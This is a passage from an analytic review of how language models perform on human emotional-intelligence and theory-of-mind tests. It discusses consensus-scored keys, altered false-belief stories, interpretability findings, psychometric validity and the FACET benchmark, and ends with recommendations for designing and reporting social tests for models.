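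The task is harder when a model has to supply the writer's exact word. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, collected about 33,700 Reddit posts and extracts in which people named their own feelings. They blanked out the emotion words, which included 251 different words, and asked 14 models to fill the gaps. GPT-4o gave the exact word 31% of the time. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with 125 million parameters trained to fill blanks in text, got 32% right. Since such a small model did as well as GPT-4o, success on this task probably depends more on predicting people's wording than on understanding the writer.

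Other results also suggest that the models made little use of the details. On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o got 35% right whether it was given the full text or an extract about a quarter as long. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference to GPT-4o and made most of the others worse. The models overused words such as "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed" where writers had chosen more varied ones, such as "disheartened" or "restless". The words writers used most often included "happy", "scared" and "tired", so a model's typical answer isn't always the typical human one.

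The posts may not have contained enough information to determine the answer, though. Shu and colleagues showed three emotion experts 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the writer had chosen words with different emotional associations. The experts didn't know which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, a difference small enough to be chance. But their most common reason for preferring the writer's word was that it fitted the surrounding details, which they gave 101 times, compared with 58 times for GPT-4o's word. They more often preferred GPT-4o's word for being specific or for matching the definition of an emotion. GPT-4o's answers may therefore have fitted textbook definitions slightly better than the writers' did, and the details of the case slightly less well.

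A model's lead over people may also shrink when it has to name the emotion instead of choosing from a list. In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 gave an accepted answer for 38 of 58 short emotional stories, while young Italian adults averaged 40. The stories were ordinary, so GPT-4 didn't reliably name even the expected emotion.

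### One model against a crowd

A model that beats the average person only by giving popular answers shouldn't beat a vote among many people. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared GPT-4o with such votes on two tests in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose one of four words for the person's mental state. The older test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, has 36 black-and-white photographs, and the newer one has 37 colour photographs of people of several races. The study used answers from 17,680 people for the older test and 9,295 for the newer one, and ran GPT-4o 100 times on each.

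They then drew random groups of people, or of GPT-4o runs, and took the most common answer in each group as its vote. The table shows the percentage of votes that matched the answer key.

| Voters | People, older test | GPT-4o, older test | People, newer test | GPT-4o, newer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 90 | 62 | 83 |
| 5 | 93 | 92 | 83 | 84 |
| 10 | 97 | 92 | 87 | 84 |
| 90 | 100 | 93 | 92 | 82 |

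GPT-4o on its own outscored about nine in ten people on each test. Akben and colleagues say that it surpassed every individual, but at least one person got all 36 items right on the older test. Five people voting together were about as accurate as GPT-4o, and ten were more accurate. Pooling GPT-4o's answers hardly helped, because each run made much the same mistakes. The models that predicted American norms also made much the same mistakes as one another.

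Large groups scored perfectly on the older test, so the keyed answer was also the most popular one on all 36 items. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would therefore get full marks, wherever the key came from. But GPT-4o wasn't simply giving the popular answer, since it consistently chose something else on two or three items.

The newer test is slightly more informative. The popular answers scored 92%, or about 34 of the 37 items, so they were wrong on about three. GPT-4o missed about six. Even if those included all three, GPT-4o did not choose the popular answer on at least three other items where that answer was right.

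Akben and colleagues also formed mixed groups in which GPT-4o had about a tenth of the votes. On the newer test, the accuracy of groups of 90 rose from 92% to 95%, a gain of only one item. Only GPT-4o's votes could have made this difference, so there was probably an item on which people were almost evenly split and GPT-4o favoured the keyed answer over the slightly more popular one. Giving popular answers can't explain that kind of success.

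Recall of the test could explain GPT-4o's lead on the older photographs, which have circulated widely. Akben and colleagues think recall is unlikely for the newer ones, which appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended. The lead was about 20 percentage points on both sets, so recall probably contributed little.

Strachan, Graziano and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, found that GPT-4o did better than people on the same two tests when the faces were upright and worse when they were upside down. The journal version (2026) adds that the pattern of GPT-4o's errors differed from people's only for upside-down faces. GPT-4o may have learned how people usually read a face, including their usual misreadings, without learning to see faces as people do. But a photograph of a pair of eyes offers few details to reason about, so these tests provide little evidence of how a model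 handles a story.

### Stories with one detail changed

Psychologists use *false-belief* stories to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In one, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the woman thinks is inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered such stories so that the character would no longer be mistaken, for instance by making the bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many examples in which GPT-3.5 answered the original story correctly but gave the same answer to the altered one, where it was wrong.

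Newly written stories don't reveal this weakness if they keep the usual plot. For a study by Michal Kosinski, a research assistant wrote forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. GPT-4 was therefore unlikely to be recalling particular stories, but it could still have done well by knowing how such stories usually go. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that studies up to 2024 commonly found that models took some account of what characters believed, but did so less well than people and failed when the story changed slightly.

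De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested whether this was still true of models from 2025. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so the researchers wrote new ones with seven kinds of change and two questions for each. They gave them to four models that write out their reasoning, and again to one of these, Claude, with its reasoning turned off. A correct answer with a correct explanation earned full credit. A model earned half credit if it came close or changed its answer when asked to explain it. The table gives the percentage of available credit earned.

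| Model | Five kinds of change (10 questions) | Object in a transparent container (2 questions) | Object on top of something (2 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the earlier failures no longer occurred. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. With reasoning, it got full credit on all ten questions of the first five kinds, including the six on which it lost half the credit without reasoning. This is direct evidence that written reasoning can help a model depart from the usual answer, though it comes from one model and ten questions.

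Nearly every model failed on the other two kinds of change. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase and leaves too. Claude reasoned that Adu hadn't seen the move, called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. The keyed answer is the suitcase, because Adu will see the flower on top of it as soon as he comes back.

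De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. They doubt that the models were just matching the story to a familiar plot, since that wouldn't explain their success on the other changes. But both explanations could be partly right. The models usually took the important fact into account when the story stated it (Jake wrote the label), but gave the familiar answer when they had to infer it from the scene. Some of the worst errors in predicting American norms, such as those about mumbling at the movies, also came from missing what the scene implied.

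The answer key is also debatable. "Where will Adu look for the flower?" could mean where he expects it to be as he walks home, in which case the chest is correct. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't tell how many people would choose the chest. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, and they may not make these two errors.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues that show why a control matters. One of the earlier study's tests included stories in which a character's belief is wrong and others in which it is right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, including o3-mini, which has settings for how much it reasons.

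| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on stories where the character was mistaken and much worse on stories where the character was right, so its average didn't change. On a test made up only of false-belief stories, it would have appeared to get far better at understanding other minds, when it had largely become readier to assume that characters were mistaken, as a respondent who expects a twist would.

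More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The full version of o1 improved from 37% to 49% on stories with correct beliefs as its reasoning effort increased, while its score on the other stories stayed between 96% and 98.5%. A model that assumes everyone is mistaken will also fail the altered stories that de Haan and colleagues wrote, so that assumption can't explain the models' success on five of the seven kinds.

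### Looking at how the answer came about

Another approach is to ask a model to explain its answers. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the Russian version of the MSCEIT without its picture sections, asking every question three times in separate chats. On a scale with a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, GPT-4 scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions, 103 to 110 for managing emotions, and 85 to 88 for using emotions to help thinking, which involves questions such as what mood suits a task.

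In the last run, the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answers to the 25 questions about understanding emotions. Two psychologists sorted the explanations into four types. The "wrong" column includes every answer except the highest-scoring one.

| Type of explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless: repeats the question or gives no reason | 5 | 4 |
| States a connection without explaining it | 6 | 0 |
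| Relies on a logical connection without spelling it out | 4 | 0 |
| Spells out the logic | 4 | 2 |

One question described a woman who was overcome with shame and began to feel worthless, and asked what she felt next. GPT-4 chose "ashamed" and explained that this word best described someone who felt ashamed. In all, five of its 19 right answers had empty explanations like this one. Vzorin and colleagues had expected such a mismatch because they suspected that a model chooses an answer and explains it through separate processes.

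The mismatch could mean that GPT-4 recognised the usual answer and then had to invent a reason for it. But GPT-4 wrote the explanation after answering, so a poor explanation doesn't show that the answer came from poor reasoning. People also often recognise an emotion without being able to say how, and Vzorin and colleagues report a similar pattern in children. The two wrong answers with clear logic are also ambiguous, because GPT-4 may have had a good reason to choose something else if the answer key reflected popular opinion.

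The sample is also too small to show that meaningless explanations and wrong answers were linked. Four of the six wrong answers had meaningless explanations. If the nine meaningless explanations had been spread at random across the 25 answers, at least four would have gone with wrong answers about one time in ten.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied ten open models with between one and about fourteen billion parameters. They drew their material from the same collection of personal events that Tak and Gratch had used.

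They first trained simple classifiers to read the emotion from the activations at each layer. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle, by layer 10 of 16 in the smallest model. They then copied activations from one story into the processing of another. When they did this in certain middle layers, the model often gave the first story's emotion as its answer to the second. At about the same depth, the smallest model began to draw on the emotionally important words in the story. The middle layers therefore help to produce the answer as well as containing information about the emotion.

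In the smallest model, the researchers also found directions in the activations that corresponded to appraisals of an event, such as how pleasant it was or who was responsible for it. Strengthening the direction for the character's own responsibility moved the model's answer from sadness towards guilt, as appraisal theory predicts.

This would be good evidence for reasoning about the case if the model normally works out who was responsible and then uses that to choose the emotion. But responsibility and guilt also go together in ordinary writing, so a model that had learned only this association might respond the same way. A more telling experiment would change an appraisal in a story where the usual association gives the wrong emotion. Tak and colleagues couldn't easily have found such stories, because they analysed only stories on which the model's answer matched the writer's. They kept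 at least 2,700 of the 6,800 stories for each model, and those they left out probably included many of the unusual ones.

A later study of false beliefs gives stronger evidence of a general method. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and found a group of components in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components were active when the representation was a photograph that no longer matched the scene, and even in tasks with no story or natural language. The model was therefore not relying only on memorised stories about mistaken people.

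The model doesn't seem to have relied only on something specific to minds either, though Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also used something of that sort. A general method of this kind could help explain the failure with the flower. It would correctly detect that Adu's memory no longer matches the room, but would give the wrong answer unless something else detected that Adu is about to see the flower. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models and Sahin and colleagues' account concerns the classic task.

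### Which account the results favour

The best evidence that models reason about the case comes from the altered stories they now solve, especially those that Claude fully solved only with written reasoning. The components that Sahin and colleagues found also support this, because they work on material that has little in common except its structure. The results with the transparent containers, the flower and the stories in which o3-mini assumed a mistake suggest instead that models rely on the typical answer, or at least on a familiar plot. The finding that GPT-4o gained nothing from reading the rest of a Reddit post is weaker evidence for the same explanation.

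Most of the results about emotions could reflect either typical answers or reasoning about the case. These are GPT-4's agreement with readers, the high scores on the eyes tests, the empty explanations and the emotion signals in the middle layers. The experiments that best separate the two explanations are about where people think things are, but a model that can work out what Adu knows may still assume that Alfonso is relieved.

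## What the scores predict in people, and whether that carries over to models

Psychologists usually don't know how a person reached an answer on one of these tests either. They trust the tests partly because people with higher scores also tend to do better elsewhere, such as in exams or at work. This is one kind of evidence for *validity*, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what the test-maker says it measures. Because validity depends on how a score is interpreted, the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, a high STEU score may be good evidence that someone knows what English speakers mean by "relief" but poor evidence that they can help a friend in trouble.

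### Four kinds of evidence

*Content* evidence concerns whether the items cover the ability. For the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues increased the number of question types from eight to twelve to sample each area of emotional reasoning more widely.

*Response-process* evidence concerns how test-takers arrive at their answers. Mayer and colleagues watched 43 adults take an early version of the test and then interviewed them, asking among other things whether the questions matched skills they used in daily life. This evidence is weak because people could say yes whether they had worked out the case or just picked the usual answer. The altered false-belief stories provide the same kind of evidence about models, and they test the process more directly than the interviews did.

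*Internal structure* concerns whether answers to different items correlate as the theory predicts. Mayer and colleagues regard emotional intelligence as one of several broad intelligences, alongside verbal and spatial ability. They expect it to correlate at about .60 with each of the others after correcting for random error, which means sharing about a third of its variation with each. But answers can also correlate because of a habit of answering in a certain way, as they may on the SECEU.

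The last kind of evidence is *relations with other measures*, such as grades, job performance or scores on other tests. Most of the argument that emotional intelligence tests are useful in practice relies on this evidence.

### Grades, jobs and relationships

*Emotional intelligence predicts academic performance* (MacCann et al., 2019) combined results from 158 sources and 42,529 students. Scores on ability tests correlated .24 with academic performance, compared with .12 for people's ratings of their own emotional intelligence. With a correlation of .24, if we pick two students at random, the one with the higher test score also has the better academic results about 58% of the time.

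Much of this link overlaps with intelligence and personality, which psychologists already measured. A correlation of .24 accounts for 5.8% of the variation in performance (.24²). After controlling for intelligence and the Big Five personality traits, MacCann and colleagues found that ability emotional intelligence explained an extra 1.7%, equivalent to a correlation of about .13. The parts of the tests about understanding and managing emotions added more (3.9% and 3.6%), perhaps because the total score also includes parts that predict less well. In their analysis, emotional intelligence was the third most important predictor, after intelligence and conscientiousness.

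The strength of the link depends on the students. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Academic Performance* (Sánchez-Álvarez, Berrios Martos and Extremera, 2020) found an average association of .31 for ability tests in secondary schools. But Abdulla Alabbasi, Alabbasi and colleagues (2023) report in their title that *Emotional intelligence weakly predicts academic success in medical programs*. Medical students have all passed a demanding selection, so they probably differ less from one another, which alone would weaken the correlation.

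The correlations with job performance are about the same size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationships Between Emotional Intelligence and Employee Outcomes* (Doǧru, 2022) combined 14 samples with 5,100 employees and found a correlation of .24 for ability tests. Correcting for imprecise measurement raised it to .28. The analysis didn't control for intelligence or personality, and some of the studies had employees rate their own performance.

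The correlation varies widely around its average of .28. Doǧru estimates that the true correlations have a standard deviation of .22 between settings, so if they follow a normal curve, about 80% of them lie between 0 and .56. The type of job may be one reason. In *Emotional Intelligence* (2010), Joseph and Newman found that higher ability scores went with better performance in jobs that demand a lot of emotional labour, which means managing feelings while dealing with people, but with worse performance in jobs that demand little of it.

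In *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* (2010), O'Boyle and colleagues found that three kinds of emotional intelligence measure had corrected correlations with job performance of between .24 and .30. After allowing for intelligence and personality, the two questionnaire-based kinds added more to prediction than ability tests did.

However, the questionnaires have an advantage unrelated to emotion, because people who describe themselves favourably on one form tend to do so on the next. Petrova (2026), in *Massive review confirms the connection between emotional intelligence and human flourishing*, describes a synthesis by Tyler Robinson and Ethan Zell of 62 meta-analyses, covering more than a million people and 77 outcomes. The links between emotional intelligence and these outcomes were strongest when people rated both their own emotional intelligence and their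 own success. They shrank considerably when only one measure was a self-report, and they were weaker for ability tests than for questionnaires.

Robinson and Zell found a strong association between emotional intelligence and satisfaction with a romantic relationship, but satisfaction is itself a self-report. *Valuing Your Partner More* notes that few studies have examined how emotional intelligence might improve a relationship, and tests whether it does so through the way people regulate their partner's emotions.

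### Other explanations for the correlations

None of these correlations shows that emotional skill causes success. They might not even show that emotional skill is what the tests pick up.

Part of the extra prediction could come from imperfect controls. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* warns that a second test can improve prediction just by adding reliable information that the first test missed. Suppose that grades depend only on intelligence, with a correlation of .50, and that an emotion test correlates .48 with intelligence and is otherwise unrelated to grades. The emotion test will then correlate .50 × .48 = .24 with grades, the same figure that MacCann and colleagues found. If the intelligence test has a reliability of .80, controlling for it removes most of this correlation, but the emotion test still explains an extra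 0.3% of the variation in grades.

That is well short of 1.7%, so random error in the intelligence test probably isn't the whole story. A bigger problem arises if the intelligence test leaves out a relevant skill. Emotion tests contain a lot of reading, and an intelligence test of abstract puzzles wouldn't control for differences in reading comprehension. MacCann and colleagues found that ability tests predicted performance better in the humanities than in science, as one would expect if reading mattered. But they also suggest that emotional skills could matter more in the humanities because subjects such as literature require students to understand people.

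Agreement with the majority is another candidate. A consensus-scored test could penalise perceptive people and still predict real success, provided such people were rare. Suppose a test is out of 20 and test-takers fall into three groups.

| Group | Share of people | Average test score | Average social success, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or poor readers | 25% | 10 | 4 |
| Ordinary | 70% | 16 | 6 |
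| Unusually perceptive | 5% | 13 | 8 |

Although the perceptive group scores below the ordinary one, test scores still correlate .77 with success, ignoring differences within the groups, because most people who depart from the majority do so by mistake. A program that gave the most common answer to every item would score 20, but the pattern in the table gives no reason to expect it to be more successful than the ordinary group, let alone the perceptive one.

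A conventional outlook might also help people directly, if teachers and managers prefer conventional people. Controlling for personality should remove some of this effect, since conscientious and agreeable people are probably more conventional. It is less likely to remove the effect of careful reading. Researchers could check by giving the same people a consensus-scored test about something unemotional and seeing whether it predicts their grades equally well. Agreement with the crowd slightly predicted soldiers' crashes, but that agreement may reflect knowledge of driving.

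The MSCEIT has been at the centre of this dispute. Andrew Maul challenged its validity in 2012, and Mayer, Salovey and Caruso replied the same year. Haag and colleagues count Maul among the critics who question the consensus and expert keys, as well as the reliability and validity of ability tests in general. If nobody has established that the keyed answers are right, a correlation with grades shows that the score predicts grades, but other evidence is needed to show that it measures emotional intelligence.

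The developers have since conceded several points about measurement by replacing the key, dropping most of the MSCEIT's rating scales and setting out to measure able people more precisely. But Mayer and colleagues still maintain that emotional intelligence predicts school achievement, job performance, social relationships and psychological health over and above other intelligences.

The correlations above support a modest version of that claim for school achievement, but the support is less consistent for job performance. Stronger versions call for caution because Davis and Mahoney found that 95% of the reviews of emotional intelligence research they examined exaggerated the evidence, typically by stating a caveat and then overriding it with a confident claim. They also found that 88% of the reviews described weaknesses in method as choices researchers could fix, rather than as possible signs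 of a problem with the concept itself.

### One score, two routes

Even perfect prediction in people wouldn't settle what a model's score means. A correlation across people shows which differences between people go together, and a model may differ from people in other ways.

A hypothetical test has 40 items. The usual answer is right on 30 of them, and some detail makes it wrong on the other 10. Ana and a model both score 32, but Ana correctly answers 24 of the first kind and 8 of the second, while the model correctly answers all 30 of the first kind and 2 of the second.

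Suppose we also know that people with high scores give better advice. This could be because people who do well on the usual items tend to do well on the unusual ones too, so the total is a good guide to both. Ana fits this pattern, so we can reasonably expect good advice from her. The model doesn't fit it, because its total comes almost entirely from the usual items.

The difference shows when the mix of cases changes. Unusual cases make up a quarter of the test, but they might make up half of the problems people bring to an adviser, perhaps because those people have already tried the usual solution. In that case, Ana will still handle 80% of the problems well, while the model will handle 60%.

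Psychologists have a formal version of this idea, called *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain it with a simple model of how a person's underlying ability affects the score on item *i*:

score on item *i* = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + random error

Here αᵢ reflects how easy the item is, and λᵢ reflects how strongly the score depends on the ability. Strong invariance requires each item to have the same α and λ in both groups, so that respondents of equal ability have the same expected score on every item, regardless of group. If we take Ana's and the model's equal totals to mean equal ability, strong invariance fails, because the unusual items are far harder for the model than for Ana and the usual items are easier.

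### The dispute over giving human tests to models

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and should develop tests designed for it. They object that test-makers calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and that a language model isn't part of that population. They also argue that the ability itself may be the wrong thing to look for, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives. Models may differ from one another along dimensions that have no human counterpart.

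They also point out that a human-like score can be easy to get. On personality questionnaires with a scale from 1 to 5, human averages are typically between 2.9 and 3.7. These questionnaires word some items in the opposite direction and reverse their scoring, so a respondent who ticks the same box every time can score near the middle and look like an average person. The SECEU has a similar weakness, because giving every emotion the same rating scores well on at least two of its items.

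Sühr and colleagues note that benchmarks may correlate because they all reflect a model's size and how much text it was trained on. *EQ-Bench*'s correlation of .97 with a general knowledge exam is consistent with this. A new social test that ranked models in the same order as *EQ-Bench* would therefore provide little evidence that either measures social skill.

To check for invariance in people, a psychologist would collect answers from a large sample and compare each item's α and λ with those from another group. This is harder with models because it isn't clear what counts as a sample. Each model could be treated as one person, or as a population, since it can adopt many characters. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few. Sühr and colleagues leave open how to define a sample, so the tests they want researchers to use instead don't yet have a settled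 form.

Sühr and colleagues' argument is strongest against a claim such as "this model has the emotional intelligence of the top tenth of people". It has less force against the claim that a model chooses the keyed answer to 85% of stories of a certain kind, which describes performance without attributing a human trait to the model. They accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative about what models can do, and that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings can change when models have learned from different data, and that a ranking of models against people can't be expected to stay the same.

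Human tests may also be useful as minimum checks, because failing can be more informative than passing. Suppose that 95% of models fit to advise people would pass a certain test, and so would 60% of unfit models, because they know the usual answers. If a model is initially as likely to be fit as unfit, a pass raises the probability that it is fit from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. A model that can't tell relief from regret in a two-sentence story is unlikely to do better with a real person's long and muddled account.

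This argument holds only if a model fails because it reasons poorly about emotions. But the small model Babbage at first failed the SECEU because of the format. The check also becomes less useful as models improve, because once nearly every new model passes, a pass no longer separates fit models from unfit ones and there are few failures to learn from.

### Do models with higher scores hold better conversations?

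The most direct test of whether scores carry over is to compare them with how models behave. Sühr and colleagues cite an experiment by Jung and colleagues (2026) that did this with human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' rankings on the questionnaires were not a valid guide to their rankings on practical tasks. Those questionnaires are about attitudes, though, and a test of ability might predict performance on such tasks better.

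Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, made a similar comparison for emotional intelligence. Their test, FACET, has 480 items in both Chinese and English, and they gave it to nine models from 2025. Of these items, 300 have keyed answers and cover five skills:

- recognising emotions that a speaker expresses openly
- recognising emotions that a speaker hides
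- predicting how someone will feel
- choosing the most suitable response to a social dilemma
- judging the severity of a suicide risk on a five-level scale

Psychologists and psychotherapists designed templates for the test items, and language models wrote most of the candidate items from examples that the experts had revised. The experts then filtered and corrected more than 800 candidates and settled the answer key.

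In the remaining items, a user describes a problem and the model replies. Lv and colleagues compared the replies in pairs on five qualities: matching the user's tone, showing understanding, helping the user explore the feeling, helping to regulate it, and sounding natural. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the nine models being tested, judged which reply was better, using criteria written by the psychologists. The researchers hid the models' names, showed each pair in both orders and penalised long replies. They turned the results into chess-style ratings, where a higher number means that a model tended to win its comparisons.

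| Model | Keyed items, Chinese (%) | Keyed items, English (%) | Conversation rating, Chinese | Conversation rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 57 | 1088 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | 54 | 825 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 53 | 994 | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 58 | 47 | 975 | 1089 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56 | 44 | 1054 | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54 | 50 | 1252 | 1080 |
| Kimi K2 | 52 | 47 | 1214 | 1263 |
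| Qwen3 235B | 47 | 40 | 996 | 891 |
| GLM 4.5 | 47 | 44 | 997 | 1150 |

GPT-5 ranked second on the keyed items in both languages, but last in Chinese conversation and second to last in English. Kimi K2 scored in the middle on the keyed items but beat GPT-5 in nearly 99% of their English comparisons, excluding draws.

One example illustrates the judge's criteria. A user had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a present, although he had recently remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao's reply addressed the contrast between the two occasions. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave a structured list of ways to communicate. Lv and colleagues also report that models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" consistently got lower ratings.

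The models fall into three profiles, based on each model's standing in conversation minus its standing on the keyed items, both in standard deviations. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are "cognitive-dominant", meaning they did relatively better on the keyed items. Kimi and GLM are "interactive-dominant", and the profiles of Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen depend on the language. Kimi's gap was almost identical in the two languages (2.00 and 2.04), so it is probably a real feature of the model. Doubao's gap fell from 1.90 in Chinese to −0.22 in English.

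Most models did poorly at recognizing hidden emotions, with a best score of 58% in Chinese and 38% in English. In one item, a wife who has caught her husband deleting messages from an ex-girlfriend asks whether she should leave the two of them to it, and the keyed answer is dissatisfaction or anger. The models often mistook this kind of restrained resistance for hurt. Scores varied most on judging suicide risk, from 34% to 77% in Chinese, and most models tended to overestimate the danger.

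The low scores may reflect flaws in the answer key as much as weaknesses in the models. For the emotion questions, a model had to choose from 62 labels, including annoyance, irritability, anger, resentment and dissatisfaction, and match the experts exactly. The key to the social dilemmas is also debatable. In one of them, a best man has seen the groom behaving promiscuously at his bachelor party, and the day before the wedding the bride asks whether he has noticed anything. The keyed answer is to advise postponing the wedding if she has serious doubts. Many sensible people would tell her to talk to the groom first, which is one of the options scored as wrong. Lv and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell how many people would agree with the key.

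The conversation ratings also have problems. Gemini's judgments agreed moderately well with those of three psychologists, with a kappa of .64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 agreed slightly more (.67), but the researchers preferred Gemini because it was more consistent across the five qualities and better at judging naturalness. Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured itself, as it placed its own English replies seventh out of nine. But the choice of judge and the penalty for length both make style count for more, and style accounts for much of GPT-5's poor result. In English, GPT-5 came last for naturalness and for matching the user's tone, but second for helping users regulate their emotions. A user who wanted practical help might have ranked the models differently.

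Lv and colleagues conclude that a model's rank on the keyed items poorly predicts how well it will converse. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two averages in the table is −.25 in Chinese and −.08 in English. With so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about −.78 to .50 in Chinese and from −.71 to .61 in English. The data are therefore evidence against a very strong positive link but are compatible with a moderate one. The Chinese correlation also depends heavily on GPT-5 and is .07 without it.

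In people, scores on ability tests correlate only about .24 with performance at work before any corrections. A study would need about 134 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. FACET therefore can't show that test scores are a worse guide to behaviour in models than in people. It also can't support the researchers' suggestion that training on human preferences produces hollow empathy, because they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

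*EQ-Bench* seems to point the other way, because its scores correlated .94 with a ranking based on which chatbot's replies people preferred. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. *EQ-Bench* compared very weak models with strong ones, and a weak model does badly at almost everything, while all nine models in FACET were strong. If *r* is the correlation in a wide range of models, and a narrower group has only a fraction *u* of the original spread in test scores, the correlation in the narrower group is typically

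*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

A correlation of *r* = .94 falls to .48 when the spread is a fifth of the original and to .27 when it is a tenth. A test could therefore distinguish a very weak model from a capable one but be little help in choosing between two capable ones. Neither study followed users to see whether they were better off after the conversation. FACET used another model to judge a single reply, and the preference ranking recorded which reply people liked.

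## How to build and report social tests for models

Whether a test should reward typical answers depends on the job the model will do. Suppose a travel app uses a model to tell visitors to Osaka whether it is rude to eat on a train. The advice should reflect what most people there think, so their average judgment is the right answer key. If the key comes from 500 adults in Osaka, it would be accurate to report that the model predicts what they find acceptable, but not to call this emotional intelligence.

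Predicting how most people would feel is a different job from helping one person. If Alfonso asks a model for advice after his supervisor leaves, the model can sensibly start by guessing that he feels what most people would. But if he then mentions a lost promotion, the model should respond to that, so a consensus key is the wrong standard for this job. Many chatbots do both jobs, so testers should report results for each separately.

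### What to collect and report

| Choice | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the share of people who chose each option | Which wrong answers are popular | Little, since researchers already have the data |
| Report the scores of a modal respondent, an equal rater and a pooled crowd | Whether typical answers could explain a model's lead over the average person | Little, once the shares are available |
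| Score separately the items on which the majority and the key differ | Whether a model can depart from the popular answer correctly | A key from another source, and many such items |
| Ask for the popular answer and the best answer in separate runs | Whether a model can tell them apart | Twice as many runs |
| Take the key from the person concerned, or from what happened later | Whether a model understands an individual | Slow and expensive data collection |
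| Write new items and keep them private | How much recall had raised the scores | Outsiders can't check the key |
| Sample raters from several cultures | Whose typical answer a model gives | Translation and recruitment |
| Score a model's prediction of how people's answers divide | Whether a model knows that people disagree | Large samples for every item |

The human average alone is a low standard. On the German teamwork test, Claude easily beat the average applicant but would have scored below the modal respondent. Readers who see both comparisons are less likely to credit Claude with unusual insight. For tests with ratings, the equal rater is a more important comparison, because it ignores the story and shouldn't score close to a strong model. The pooled crowd (for example, the majority vote of ten people) shows how well ordinary judgment does once individual errors cancel out.

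To keep the items private, researchers can list the share of people who gave each answer under the item's number and withhold its text. They can also retire some items after each round of testing and publish those in full, so that others can check the answer key. Private items don't stay private forever anyway, since anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the questions.

The two-question design works best on items like the altered Alfonso story. A model that answers that most people would expect relief, but that sadness is the best answer, has identified both the usual reaction and the exception. If it answers "relief" to both questions, it has probably missed the detail. Answering "sadness" to both may mean it predicts that most people would notice the detail too, so researchers should also put both questions to people. The questions need separate runs because naming the popular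 answer first may push the model toward a different answer to the second question. For the same reason, the test should include the unaltered story, where "relief" is the right answer to both. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested rarely distinguished their own view from most people's, but the statements weren't chosen to make the majority wrong.

Scoring a predicted spread of answers needs a rule that doesn't reward overconfidence. One such rule sums the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares. The table compares this rule with proportion scoring on the earlier example, in which people split 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent.

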